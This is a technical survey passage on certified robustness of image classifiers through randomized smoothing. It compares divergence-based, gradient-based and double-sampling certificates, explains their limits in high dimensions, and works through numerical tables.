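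Dvijotham and colleagues extended the approach to f-divergences, which have the form ∫ q₀ f(q₁/q₀) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* describes the method as using a larger, convex set in place of the set of noise distributions that an attacker can produce. The certificate must then also hold for distributions that no allowed perturbation produces, which can lower the bound. But this larger set reduces the search to three unknown probabilities, those of the top class, the runner-up and all other classes combined.

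The size of this loss depends on f. The hockey-stick divergences, with f(t) = (t − k)₊, measure the smallest η exactly, so they recover the tight certificate. The table compares the methods for p = 0.8 and σ = 1.

| Method | Lower bound at length 0.5 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy with the textbook η, best k | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Rényi divergence, best order | 0.59 | 0.67 |
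| Hockey-stick divergence, best k | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Classical lemma | 0.63 | 0.84 |

Divergences that give looser bounds are still useful when the noise is complicated. The classical lemma requires us to rank all noisy inputs by their likelihood ratio, which can be intractable if the noise combines many random choices. Rényi divergences, by contrast, add up across independent sources of noise.

### What changes when the facts change

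Adding a constraint cannot lower the exact bound, because it can only remove candidates from the set over which we minimize. In the dual problem, setting the new constraint's multiplier to zero recovers the old bound. A numerical solver that stops early may return a weaker bound with two constraints than with one, but we can avoid this by starting it from the old multiplier, with zero for the new one. The new measurement must be correct, since a wrong value may exclude the real classifier from the candidates.

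Replacing an equality with an inequality enlarges the set of candidates and can lower the bound. In the four-cell example, the bound was 0.80 when the class probability was exactly 0.8 and the second measurement exactly 0.92. If we know only that these two probabilities are at least 0.8 and 0.92, the function ψ = (1, 1, 0.2, 1) becomes a candidate. Its class probability is 0.84 at the clean input and 0.76 after the perturbation. The new bound of 0.76 is also tight given this weaker information.

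Requiring the predicted class's probability to stay above one half also gives a tight radius only when there are two classes, as Lee and colleagues note. If σ = 1, the top class has probability 0.45 and no other class has more than 0.1, this rule certifies no radius, whereas the formula that includes the runner-up gives a radius of 0.58. Researchers accept the looser bound because the runner-up formula requires reliable probability estimates for every class, which Lee and colleagues consider statistically challenging.

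### How far a real classifier can be from the worst case

A tight bound can still be far from the true probability for a particular classifier. An example is the earlier base classifier whose predicted class fills a ball centred on x, with p = 0.8 and σ = 1. Suppose the input has 3,072 coordinates, like the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. A perturbation of length 1 lowers the class probability only from 0.80 to about 0.796, but the certificate guarantees only that it is at least 0.44. The class probability stays above one half up to a length of about 8, almost ten times the certified radius.

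For trained networks, we rarely know the true worst case. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) describes a persistent gap between certified robustness and the robustness observed under attack. A stronger attack might close part of this gap by lowering the observed robustness, so the gap doesn't show how loose the certificates are.

Ettedgui and colleagues calculated the gap exactly for some simple decision regions, using noise that is uniform over a ball of radius b. The worst-case classifier is easy to find for this noise. It assigns the predicted class to as many points as possible that are in the ball around x but not in the ball around x + δ, because these points no longer count after the perturbation. It assigns the other class to every point that is only in the ball around x + δ, where the measurement at x provides no information. The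 bound is therefore p minus the fraction of the ball around x that lies outside the ball around x + δ, or zero if this difference is negative.

They then let the other class occupy a cone with its tip at x and proved that the most damaging perturbation of a given length points along the cone's axis. If the cone is extremely thin, the base classifier returns the predicted class almost everywhere, so the probability of that class stays near 1 before and after the perturbation. But the certificate can guarantee only the share of the ball that overlaps with its shifted copy. With a shift of b/10, two discs overlap by 94%, but two balls in 3,072 dimensions overlap by only about 0.6%, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. As the dimension grows, the certificate tends to 0, and the gap between it and the true probability tends to 1.

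The gap shrinks as the cone widens, and it vanishes when the angle between the cone's axis and its side reaches arccos(r/(2b)). For small perturbations this angle is close to a right angle, so the boundary is almost flat. The same result holds for wedges between two flat boundaries. In simulations with 200,000 samples for each angle and dimension, the underestimation in high dimensions was large at almost every angle.

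The limit of 1 depends partly on the choice of noise. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so the one-constraint bound tends to 1 as p tends to 1, and it is close to the true value for a classifier that returns the same class almost everywhere. The ball example shows that Gaussian certificates can still be far from tight for decision regions of other shapes.

Ettedgui and colleagues tested whether such gaps occur in practice by looking for a sign of underestimation that can be detected without knowing the decision region. For uniform noise, the worst-case classifier confines the predicted class to the ball used for the measurement, so noise from a slightly larger ball must give that class a lower probability. If the probability rises instead, the real classifier is not a worst case and the certificate underestimates its robustness.

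They applied this test to CIFAR-10 with three networks, trained with uniform noise of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and enlarged each radius by 0.05. The probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, which suggests that underestimation is common. However, the test counts every rise, however small, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. Some of the smallest rises may also be due to sampling error. The test can also miss cases, because a falling probability doesn't prove that a certificate is exact.

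### Why one probability is not enough in high dimension

The limits are more severe if we measure a perturbation by the largest change to any one coordinate, as in attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Suppose the noise is independent across d coordinates, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in each, and the attacker adds the same amount a to every coordinate. The average of the noise has a standard deviation of only σ/√d, but the attack shifts that average by a. A classifier that depends on the average can therefore be sensitive to a very small a.

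Let this classifier return the predicted class when the average lies below a threshold, with the threshold set so that the class probability at x is p. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, places the threshold at most (σ/√d)√(p/(1 − p)) above the average of x. After the attack, the median of the noisy average is at least a − σ/√d above the average of x. The class probability is therefore no more than one half once a exceeds

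(σ/√d) (1 + √(p/(1 − p))).

No certificate that uses p alone can succeed beyond this limit, whatever the shape of the noise in each coordinate. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.8/255 per pixel value, and the Gaussian certificate reaches only 0.4/255. More noise would raise the limit but also make the picture harder for the base classifier to classify.

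*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar limit for smoothing distributions in general. When a perturbation's size is its largest change to any coordinate, the limit on the certifiable size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. When the size is Euclidean length, the limit stays constant as d grows. The result applies "if all one uses are the probabilities of labels" under the smoothing noise.

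That condition matters because the argument relies on a bad classifier with the measured p. If another measurement rules out that classifier and others like it, the limit no longer applies. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* gives an example in which the base classifier is correct throughout a ball around x that contains a fixed share of the noise. The one-constraint certificate then has a Euclidean radius that does not depend on d, but adding a measurement under a second noise distribution can raise the radius to the order of √d. Changing every coordinate by an amount a moves the input a distance of a√d, so a radius of this order protects against a fixed change per coordinate in any dimension. Ettedgui and colleagues attribute the limits to the information that certificates use, not to smoothing itself, and prove that using enough noise distributions can bring the bound arbitrarily close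 to the true worst case.

### Does a tight certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that even a valid certificate offers less protection than its name suggests, because it bounds the distance to the nearest input that receives a different class but does not establish that the current class is correct. In their example, a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 at every input is useless but receives a certificate everywhere. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, so having one does not show that an input is clean. An attacker who can see the certified radii also learns where not to search for adversarial examples.

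This objection can be partly answered. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most 0.5 and the input we receive has a certified radius of 0.8. The original input then lies within the certified region, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same answer. We can't tell from the certificate whether someone altered the input, but it proves that no alteration of up to 0.5 changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker's limit is known and within the certified radius. The certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, which researchers can check only on labelled test images.

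The attacker's limit is harder to justify outside a benchmark. A Euclidean certificate may not cover a small rotation of an image, which can change many pixel values by large amounts. Even for changes to individual pixel values, a Euclidean radius of R guarantees protection only up to R/√d per value if the attacker may change all of them. Cullen and colleagues add that current radii are often too small to rule out imperceptible perturbations. They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, but fear that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other security measures. They offer no experiment to test this claim about behavior. They recommend that developers show certificates only to trusted users and that researchers test them on data and threats closer to real use.

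They also need carefully checked code, because the proofs assume exact real numbers, while computers round them. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) exploits this difference with a base classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes. The classifier checks whether rounding in a noisy copy reveals that the copy came from one of the first 1,000 test images and, if so, returns the correct group. Otherwise it looks at a single pixel value. The usual procedure with σ = 1 certified a radius of 3 for all 1,000 images, but each of them has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The perturbation changes one pixel value by 240/255 and every other value by 1/255.

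## How much does knowing the gradient improve the bound?

The gradient of the class probability at x points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. A gradient certificate applies the generalized lemma with one constraint for the class probability p and one for each component of the gradient. For perturbations of limited Euclidean length, the gain is modest. With p = 0.8 and σ = 1, the certified radius rises from 0.84 to at most 1.27. The gain can be much larger for perturbations restricted in other ways.

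Two groups found this certificate independently in 2020. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) calls it first-order because it uses first derivatives. Levine and colleagues call it second-order because it limits curvature, the rate at which the slope can change. They built on work by Singla and Feizi, who had certified larger radii for shallow networks by bounding how fast the gradient changes.

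### Why the gradient fits the lemma

The base classifier's answer jumps at a boundary, but the class probability ∫ψ(z)q₀(z)dz changes gradually, because x enters it only through the noise density q₀. Differentiating the Gaussian density with respect to x multiplies it by (z − x)/σ², which gives

gradient = (1/σ²) ∫ ψ(z) (z − x) q₀(z) dz.

The integral is the average displacement of the noisy copies from x, counting the displacement as zero for copies that the base classifier assigns to another class. If most copies that keep the predicted class lie to the left of x, the gradient points left. We can therefore estimate the gradient from the base classifier's predictions alone.

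The formula is also linear in ψ. Each component of the gradient is an integral of ψ against a fixed function, (zᵢ − xᵢ)q₀(z)/σ², so fixing the gradient gives constraints of the form the lemma requires. The function changes sign where zᵢ = xᵢ, which the lemma allows.

### The worst-case region

To shorten the formulas, place x at the origin and measure all lengths in multiples of σ, so that the noise has standard deviation 1. The gradient in these units is σ times the original one. Let the perturbation have length r and point along the first axis. The likelihood ratio is then exp(rz₁ − r²/2). After we divide the multiplier rule by q₀(z) and absorb the constant factor into the multipliers, the worst-case classifier assigns the predicted class where

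exp(rz₁) ≤ a·z + b.

Here b comes from the multiplier for the class probability, and the vector a comes from the multipliers for the gradient. In the classical lemma a is zero, so the likelihood ratio has to stay below a fixed threshold. When the gradient is known, the threshold varies linearly with position.

A small colour image with 3,072 pixel values has 3,073 multipliers, but all except three are zero if we choose the axes well. Let the first axis follow the perturbation and the second follow the part of the gradient perpendicular to it. The gradient then has no component along the remaining axes. If a₃ were positive, then for any fixed values of the other coordinates, the inequality would hold once z₃ passed some threshold. The points with the predicted class would therefore lie, on average, on the positive side of the third axis, and the gradient would have a positive component there.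 Since that component is zero, a₃ cannot be positive, and the same argument with the signs reversed shows that it cannot be negative.

The region therefore depends only on z₁ and z₂, however many pixels the image has. If a₂ is positive, we can solve the inequality for z₂. At z₁ = t, the chance that z₂ falls in the region is Φ(c(t)) with

c(t) = (b + a₁t − exp(rt))/a₂.

Let φ be the standard normal density, and let g₁ and g₂ be the components of the gradient along the perturbation and perpendicular to it. Mohapatra and colleagues find a₁, a₂ and b from three equations:

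- ∫ φ(t) Φ(c(t)) dt = p,
- ∫ t φ(t) Φ(c(t)) dt = g₁,
- ∫ φ(t) φ(c(t)) dt = g₂.

The lower bound on the class probability after the perturbation is ∫ φ(t − r) Φ(c(t)) dt. All the integrals are one-dimensional, so a computer can evaluate them quickly.

The signs of the multipliers again determine which estimates keep the bound valid. When p is above one half, b and a₂ are positive, so lower estimates of p and g₂ are safe. The multiplier a₁ can have either sign. If it is negative, a lower estimate of g₁ is not safe, so Mohapatra and colleagues drop the constraint on g₁ and solve the remaining two equations with a₁ = 0.

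### Euclidean perturbations and the slab

The most damaging perturbation of a given Euclidean length points directly against the gradient. In that direction g₂ is zero, so the argument that removed a₃ also removes a₂, and the rule becomes

exp(rz₁) ≤ a₁z₁ + b.

An exponential curve bends upwards, so a straight line can lie above it on only one interval, w₂ ≤ z₁ ≤ w₁. The predicted class therefore occupies a slab between two parallel planes perpendicular to the gradient, with other classes on both sides. The two measurements fix the positions of the planes:

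Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p and φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖gradient‖.

In the original units, the class probability after a perturbation of length r is at least Φ(w₁ − r/σ) − Φ(w₂ − r/σ). The certified radius is the r at which this bound equals 0.5.

The second equation has the sign that Levine and colleagues use. Mohapatra and colleagues print it with w₁ and w₂ exchanged, which would give the distance in the direction of the gradient, where the class probability initially rises. For p = 0.8, σ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.14, the exchanged equation gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.01.

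No other direction is worse, because a₁ and b are both positive. The slope a₁ is positive because the line crosses a rising curve at two points. A slab that contains more than half of the noise must also contain x, where z₁ = 0 and the rule becomes 1 ≤ b. Since a₁ is positive, relaxing the constraint on the slope along the perturbation from "equal to −‖gradient‖" to "at least −‖gradient‖" does not change the minimum. Every direction satisfies the relaxed constraint, because the class probability falls fastest directly against the gradient. The bound from this one slab therefore holds in every direction, and the Euclidean certificate needs only the gradient's length.

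The positive signs also keep the bound valid when we replace p with a lower estimate and the gradient's length with an upper estimate. In the four-cell example, by contrast, a second measurement could make the multiplier of p negative.

### The numbers for p = 0.8

For a given p, the gradient cannot be longer than φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, and a half-space attains this limit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which takes the limit from Salman and colleagues, uses it to derive the classical radius in another way. If the class probability always falls at the fastest permitted rate, the distance over which it drops from p to one half is

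∫ σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(s)) ds, taken from s = 0.5 to s = p,

which equals σΦ⁻¹(p). The classical certificate thus describes a fall at full speed from the start. A shorter gradient at x proves that the fall begins more slowly.

With p = 0.8 and σ = 1, the longest possible gradient has length 0.28. The table gives the planes and the certified radius for this gradient and for three shorter ones.

| Gradient length | Far plane w₂ | Near plane w₁ | Certified radius |
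|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | none | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.21 | −2.03 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.14 | −1.68 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0 | −1.28 | 1.28 | 1.27 |

When the gradient has its maximum length, the slab is the half-space of the classical lemma and the radius does not change. A gradient half that long raises the radius by only a fifth, and a gradient of zero, the best case, raises it by only about half.

This is because the slope can steepen quickly away from x. Suppose the gradient at x is zero. For the worst-case slab, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the class probability only to 0.745, compared with 0.634 for the half-space, but the probability is already falling at two thirds of the fastest rate possible for that value. At length 1, it is falling at more than nine tenths of the fastest rate possible for its value there. The zero gradient at x delays the fall by a fraction of the noise's standard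 deviation and has little other effect.

The shape of the slab gives another explanation. Levine and colleagues point out that the gradient can be zero when the other classes lie in just two regions on opposite sides of x, an arrangement they call a sandwich, rather than being spread evenly around it. The perturbation then moves towards one region, which has probability (1 − p)/2, half the total for the other classes. The radius is therefore close to the classical radius for a class probability of (1 + p)/2, but slightly smaller because the noise still reaches the region on the far side.

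The table shows how the largest possible gain depends on p, again with σ = 1.

| Class probability p | Classical radius | Radius with zero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Knowing the gradient helps most for inputs on which the smoothed classifier is least certain. When p is near one half, even a small drop in probability can make the certificate fail, so it matters a great deal that the probability falls slowly at first when the gradient is zero. At p = 0.51, a zero gradient makes the radius more than eight times as large, although it remains small. At p = 0.99, the radius grows by only 11%, because halving the probability in the thin tail of a normal distribution barely moves the tail's boundary.

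On the scale of Φ⁻¹(p), the class probability of any smoothed classifier changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Levine and colleagues conclude from the gradient certificate that smoothing cannot approximate every function with this property. For example, a function that is flat at x and drops at the full rate immediately beyond it satisfies the limit on slope but violates the certificate's limit on curvature, so no base classifier can produce it after smoothing.

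With more than two classes, we get an upper bound on each rival's probability by applying the same calculation to the probability of not receiving that class and subtracting the result from 1. Checking only the runner-up is no longer enough. Suppose one rival has probability 0.10 and zero gradient, while another has probability 0.08 and the largest gradient possible for that value. After a perturbation of length 1, the first rival's probability can be at most 0.26, but the second's can reach 0.34. Levine and colleagues note that a certificate built from these separate bounds is valid but may not be tight, since a single base classifier might not produce all the worst cases at once.

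### Other kinds of perturbation

The certified region is the set of all perturbed inputs at which the certificate succeeds. The Euclidean radius measures only how far this region extends in its narrowest direction. When only p is known, the region is a ball. Knowing the gradient extends it by different amounts in different directions. For p = 0.8, σ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.14, the region reaches 1.01 against the gradient, at least 1.27 at right angles to it and 1.67 along it.

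Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the reach never increases as the perturbation turns away from the gradient. The worst-case classifier for a given perturbation places the predicted class mostly on the side the gradient points towards. Turning the perturbation slightly further from the gradient therefore moves the perturbed input away from that class and lowers this classifier's probability for it. The classifier still meets the constraints at x, so it remains a candidate for the worst case, and the bound in the new direction can be no higher than this lower probability.

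They also prove that the certified region is convex. The worst-case region for any perturbed input is the set of points z where exp(rz₁) − a·z − b is at most zero, and it is convex because this function is convex. Along any line segment, the Gaussian-smoothed probability of a convex region is never below the smaller of its values at the two ends. If the certificate succeeds at two inputs, consider a third on the segment between them. The worst-case classifier for the third input is also a candidate at the other two, so it gives the predicted class a probability above one half at both. The probability is therefore above one half at the third input too, and the certificate succeeds there.

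Because the certified region is convex, it is easy to certify perturbations by their ℓ1 norm, the sum of their absolute changes. The perturbations with ℓ1 norm at most R form a body with 2d corners, where d is the number of coordinates, and each corner changes a single coordinate by R. If all the corners lie in the certified region, so does the whole body. The region extends least far toward the corner that points most directly against the gradient. That corner changes the coordinate with the largest gradient component, in the direction that lowers the class probability. The ℓ1 certificate therefore needs only the gradient's length and its largest component.

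For an image, the gradient usually has many nonzero components, so changing any one pixel value moves the input almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the class probability falls slowly at first. The gradient's large component perpendicular to the perturbation also rules out slabs that face it. A Euclidean attacker avoids both obstacles by changing all pixel values together, directly against the gradient. An attacker who may alter only the red channel is between these two cases, because only the red part of the gradient lies in the permitted directions.

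When the gradient is zero, the bound is the same in every direction, so the certified region is again a ball, and the ℓ1 and single-channel radii grow by the same factor as the Euclidean radius. The additional gain for restricted attacks comes from a gradient that is large but points away from the changes the attacker is allowed to make.

A linear classifier shows how large this gain can be. Its predicted class fills a half-space, so its gradient has the maximum length for the given p. Any other ψ with the same class probability must remove the predicted class from some points inside the half-space and assign it to an equally probable set outside. This moves the average displacement of the copies in that class towards the outside and shortens the component of the gradient that points into the half-space. The linear classifier is therefore the only ψ that matches both the class probability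 and the gradient, apart from differences on a set of zero volume. As a result, the bound equals the true class probability at every input, and the certificate succeeds throughout the half-space.

The Euclidean radius of this classifier stays at σΦ⁻¹(p), which was already exact, but the other radii change. Let p = 0.8 and σ = 1, and suppose the linear classifier weights all 3,072 pixel values equally.

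| Permitted perturbation | Radius from p alone | Radius with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| any, measured by Euclidean length | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| red channel only, measured by Euclidean length | 0.84 | 1.46 |
| any, measured by the sum of absolute changes | 0.84 | 47 |

If the linear classifier instead depends on one pixel value, knowing the gradient improves the bound for attacks that limit the largest change to any coordinate. Using p alone, we can certify a change of only 0.84/√3072 ≈ 0.015 per pixel value, but the gradient raises this to 0.84. The impossibility result for such attacks uses a classifier that depends on the average of all coordinates. We can rule out that classifier here because the measured gradient has maximum length and points along a single axis.

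Trained networks are not linear, so their gains are smaller. On photographs, Mohapatra and colleagues found marginal gains in Euclidean radii but significant gains in ℓ1 radii and in radii for perturbations confined to the red channel. The best ℓ1 results from smoothing with uniform noise were still higher, but uniform noise performs poorly against Euclidean perturbations. Using the gradient with Gaussian noise is therefore most attractive when one classifier has to withstand several kinds of attack.

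### Models that predict a number

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) extends the method to models that predict a quantity such as an angle or an age. The smoothed prediction is the average output over Gaussian noise, and the certificate limits how far this average can move. Since outputs need not lie between 0 and 1, the paper uses the variance C of the outputs under the noise to limit the worst case. Variance is quadratic in the unknown function, so the generalized lemma does not apply. Zhang and Frank instead use the calculus of variations, as Neyman and Pearson did for the classical lemma.

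Without the gradient, a perturbation of length r can shift the prediction by at most

√C · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1).

If the gradient has length γ, the limit becomes

√(C − σ²γ²) · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + rγ.

For a linear model, C equals σ²γ², so the first term vanishes and only rγ remains. This is the linear model's actual shift, so the certificate is exact here too.

Knowing the gradient gives a larger relative gain when we tolerate less change in the prediction. With σ = 1, C = 1 and γ = 0, if the prediction may change by 1, which equals the standard deviation of the outputs, the gradient raises the certified radius from 0.83 to 1.07. If the prediction may change by only 0.1, the radius rises from 0.10 to 0.37. The relative gain is also larger for class probabilities near one half, where a small change can change the predicted class.

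In a test that estimated people's ages from photographs with a tolerance of six years, adding the gradient raised the mean certified radius from 1.65 to 2.15. Both certificates used the same noise level and the same limits on possible ages. Zhang and Frank report a larger increase, by a factor of 2.33, for predicting the rotation of handwritten digits. But each certificate in that comparison used its own best noise level, 0.75 with the gradient and 0.06 without, so the increase also includes the benefit of being able to use more noise.

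### A negative result or a way around the limits?

Levine and colleagues call the small Euclidean gain a "fundamental negative result". Their certificate is tight, so no proof can give a larger radius from p and the gradient's length alone. Knowing the gradient's direction would not help either, since the attacker can choose the worst direction. They suggest that this result should guide, and perhaps limit, further work on certificates that use derivatives.

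Mohapatra and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by considering all derivatives at x, not only the first. They prove that the Taylor series of a Gaussian-smoothed class probability around x converges to the true probability at every input. Their proof bounds the terms of the series. If no coordinate changes by more than R, the ratio of successive bounds is at most 2R/(σ√(k + 1)) at order k. For every R, this ratio tends to zero as k grows, so the series converges.

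Together, the derivatives at x therefore determine the class probability everywhere. If we used them all as constraints, every remaining candidate would have the same smoothed probability, and the bound would equal the true value. The certificate would then be loose only because we compare the predicted class's probability with one half instead of with the probabilities of its rivals. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that the impossibility results, which assume that we know only the class probabilities at x, do not apply to certificates that use derivatives.

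The two results are compatible because they concern different amounts of information. In the earlier example of a ball-shaped region in 3,072 dimensions, knowing that the gradient is zero raises the certified radius from 0.84 to 1.27, still far short of the true distance of about 8. Levine and colleagues' theorem implies that p and the gradient alone cannot close the remaining gap, while Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem implies that the full set of derivatives would close it.

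The tightness proof does not extend to second derivatives, which could distinguish the ball from the slab. In the direction across the slab, the second derivative of the class probability at x is about −0.45. For the ball, it is about −0.007 in every direction. Measuring the second derivative would therefore rule out the slab as a worst case for the ball. So Levine and colleagues' result is good evidence against relying on the gradient for Euclidean radii, but weaker evidence against using higher derivatives in general.

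We cannot tell from the convergence theorem how many derivatives a useful certificate needs. An input with 3,072 coordinates has about 4.7 million distinct second derivatives, and the number grows rapidly with the order. The derivatives must also be estimated accurately. In the Taylor series with σ = 1, the eighth derivative along a perturbation of length 8 has the coefficient 8⁸/8! ≈ 416, so an error of 0.001 in that derivative would change the predicted class probability by about 0.4. Ettedgui and colleagues accept that derivatives can in theory reconstruct the smoothed classifier, but object that even the first derivatives take an extremely large amount of computation. Mohapatra and colleagues reduce the computation by estimating only the lengths and largest components that their formulas use, and they describe the gradient certificate as a proof of concept.

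## How much does testing the classifier under other kinds of noise improve it?

Testing under other kinds of noise can increase the certified distance far more than measuring the gradient does, but only if the noise suits the classifier. Suppose again that the base classifier's predicted class fills a ball around x, with 3,072 coordinates, p = 0.8 and σ = 1. The smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same up to a distance of 8.2, but we can certify only 0.84 from p alone and 1.27 from p and the gradient. If we replace the gradient with the class probability under noise confined to that ball, we can certify the full 8.2, but this falls to 1.08 if the noise fills a ball half a per cent wider.

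### One noise to predict, others to measure

The noise used for prediction is part of the smoothed classifier, so increasing it to get a better certificate can reduce accuracy. Ettedgui and colleagues therefore keep one noise distribution for prediction and run the base classifier under others only to learn where it returns the predicted class. These extra runs affect the certificate but not the prediction, so they cannot reduce accuracy.

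Each extra measurement adds a linear constraint, as in the four-cell example. We can also choose the measurement noise separately for each input. Doing this with the prediction noise would be risky, because an attacker could alter the input so that the procedure picks a bad noise level. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* adapts only the measurement noise, which leaves the smoothed classifier unchanged, so every choice yields a valid certificate.

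The similarly named *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does adapt the prediction noise. One smoothed model estimates a suitable noise level for the input, and a second predicts with that level. Both steps must be certified, and the final radius is the smaller of their two certified radii. The first model adds no constraint to the worst-case search, and the proof uses Lipschitz continuity instead of the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

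### The two-constraint problem

Let f₁ and f₀ again be the densities of the prediction noise around x and x + δ. Let f₂ be the density of the second noise around x, and let p₂ be the class probability under it. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* solves the problem:

minimise ∫ψf₀ over all ψ with 0 ≤ ψ ≤ 1, subject to ∫ψf₁ = p and ∫ψf₂ = p₂.

The worst-case classifier assigns the predicted class where

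f₀(z) < k₁f₁(z) + k₂f₂(z).

In the paper's notation, the rule is p(ε − δ) < λ₁p(ε) + λ₂q(ε), where ε = z − x is the noise, p and q are the densities of the two noises, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the multipliers. This is the generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma's rule. The paper remarks that the Neyman-Pearson lemma can no longer support the certificate, but that is true only of the classical lemma. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) state in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* that the method rests on Chernoff and Scheffe's generalization.

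We can find the multipliers by maximising the dual function D, as in the general case. Its slope in k₁ is p minus the probability of the rule's region under f₁, and its slope in k₂ is p₂ minus the region's probability under f₂. Both slopes are zero at the maximum, so the region there matches both measurements. The paper states the dual as the problem of finding multipliers whose region matches p and p₂, then computing that region's probability after the perturbation. Usually only one pair of multipliers fits.

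The rule becomes simpler when the second noise is the prediction noise restricted to a ball around x. If the ball contains a share ν of the prediction noise, then f₂ equals f₁/ν inside the ball and zero outside. The rule then compares the likelihood ratio f₀/f₁ with k₁ + k₂/ν inside the ball and with k₁ outside.

We also know from the two measurements that νp₂ of the class probability comes from inside the ball and p − νp₂ from outside. We can therefore minimise over the two parts separately, each with one constraint, so applying the classical lemma twice is enough. If the second noise is instead a wider or narrower version of the first, the problem does not split and we need the generalized lemma.

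### When the second noise fits the decision region

The first main theorem of *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* is about a second noise that covers exactly the region R where the base classifier returns the predicted class. Then p₂ = 1, so every candidate must assign the predicted class throughout R, apart from a set of zero volume. R already has probability p under the prediction noise, and each candidate's total must equal p, so no candidate can assign that class outside R. The true classifier is therefore the only candidate left, and the bound equals the true class probability at every perturbed input.

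The certified radius therefore equals the true radius when there are two classes. With C classes, the same argument needs C − 1 extra noise distributions, each matched to a different class. The full set of derivatives at x can also determine the smoothed classifier, but there are infinitely many.

This theorem gives no method for finding R. A neural network's decision region has no simple description, and if we had one, we could compute the class probability after a perturbation directly. The practical question is how well a simpler region can approximate R. The ball-shaped classifier illustrates what happens when the fit is imperfect. The table shows the certified radius for three choices of the second noise, each of which is the Gaussian prediction noise restricted to a ball.

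| Share of the prediction noise in the ball | Ball's radius | Measured p₂ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| no second measurement | – | – | 0.84 |
| 70% | 55.8 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 80%, the decision region itself | 56.0 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 90% | 56.3 | 0.89 | 1.08 |

A ball that is slightly too small still gives most of the true radius, because we learn that the classifier always returns the predicted class inside it. Only the remaining probability of 0.1 can be misplaced in the worst case.

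With the larger ball, we learn that the classifier returns another class on 11% of the noisy copies, but we don't learn where those copies are. They actually lie in a thin layer all around the ball's edge, but the worst-case classifier puts them on the side that the perturbation moves towards, much as it does when we know only p. A measurement of exactly 1 is so valuable because the worst-case classifier then has no errors to move.

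### Thin shells and broader noise

In high dimensions, Gaussian noise vectors with standard deviation σ nearly all have lengths close to σ√d. For an ImageNet photograph with d = 150,528 pixel values, this is about 388σ, and 80% of the vectors have lengths between 387.1σ and 388.9σ. If the standard deviation is 0.8σ instead, the lengths are close to 310σ. The two kinds of noise almost never produce the same points, so measuring the classifier's answers under the second gives almost no information about its answers under the first.

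Shu and colleagues show that, in high dimensions, replacing the square in the exponent of the Gaussian density with another power hardly changes the certified radius for a given class probability.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* therefore predicts with a broader noise, which it calls generalized Gaussian. Its density is proportional to

‖ε‖^(−(d − 2a)) exp(−a‖ε‖²/(dσ²)),

where the parameter a controls how much the lengths vary. The mean squared length is σ²d, as for ordinary Gaussian noise, and a = d/2 gives the ordinary Gaussian density. For small a, the first factor favours points close to x and the lengths spread out. The experiments on ImageNet use a = 4, for which 80% of the noise vectors have lengths between 256σ and 501σ. A second noise can now overlap with much of the first without matching it precisely.

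### A radius that grows with the dimension

The second main theorem of *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* replaces exact knowledge of the decision region with an assumption about a ball. Suppose that the base classifier returns the correct class throughout a ball around x, except on a set of zero volume. The ball must contain a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so in high dimensions its radius is close to σ√d. Let the prediction noise be generalized Gaussian with a at most 15, and let the measurement noise be the same noise restricted to the ball. Then, if d is large enough, the certified radius is at least

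0.02σ√d.

For ImageNet this is 0.02 × 388σ ≈ 7.8σ. Certifying 7.8σ from p alone, with Gaussian prediction noise, would require a class probability within 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of 1.

The theorem guarantees that the prediction stays the same if an attacker changes every coordinate by up to 0.02σ, for any d. With σ = 0.25, that is 1.3/255 per pixel value, compared with 0.4/255 if we know only that p = 0.99 under Gaussian noise. For images, no certified radius can grow faster than √d, because two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √d apart.

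The proof uses only the second measurement and drops the constraint on p, so it doesn't need the generalized lemma. Since p₂ = 1, every candidate classifier assigns the predicted class everywhere inside the ball. The worst candidate assigns it nowhere else, so its probability for that class after the perturbation is the chance that a noisy copy of x + δ lands in the ball.

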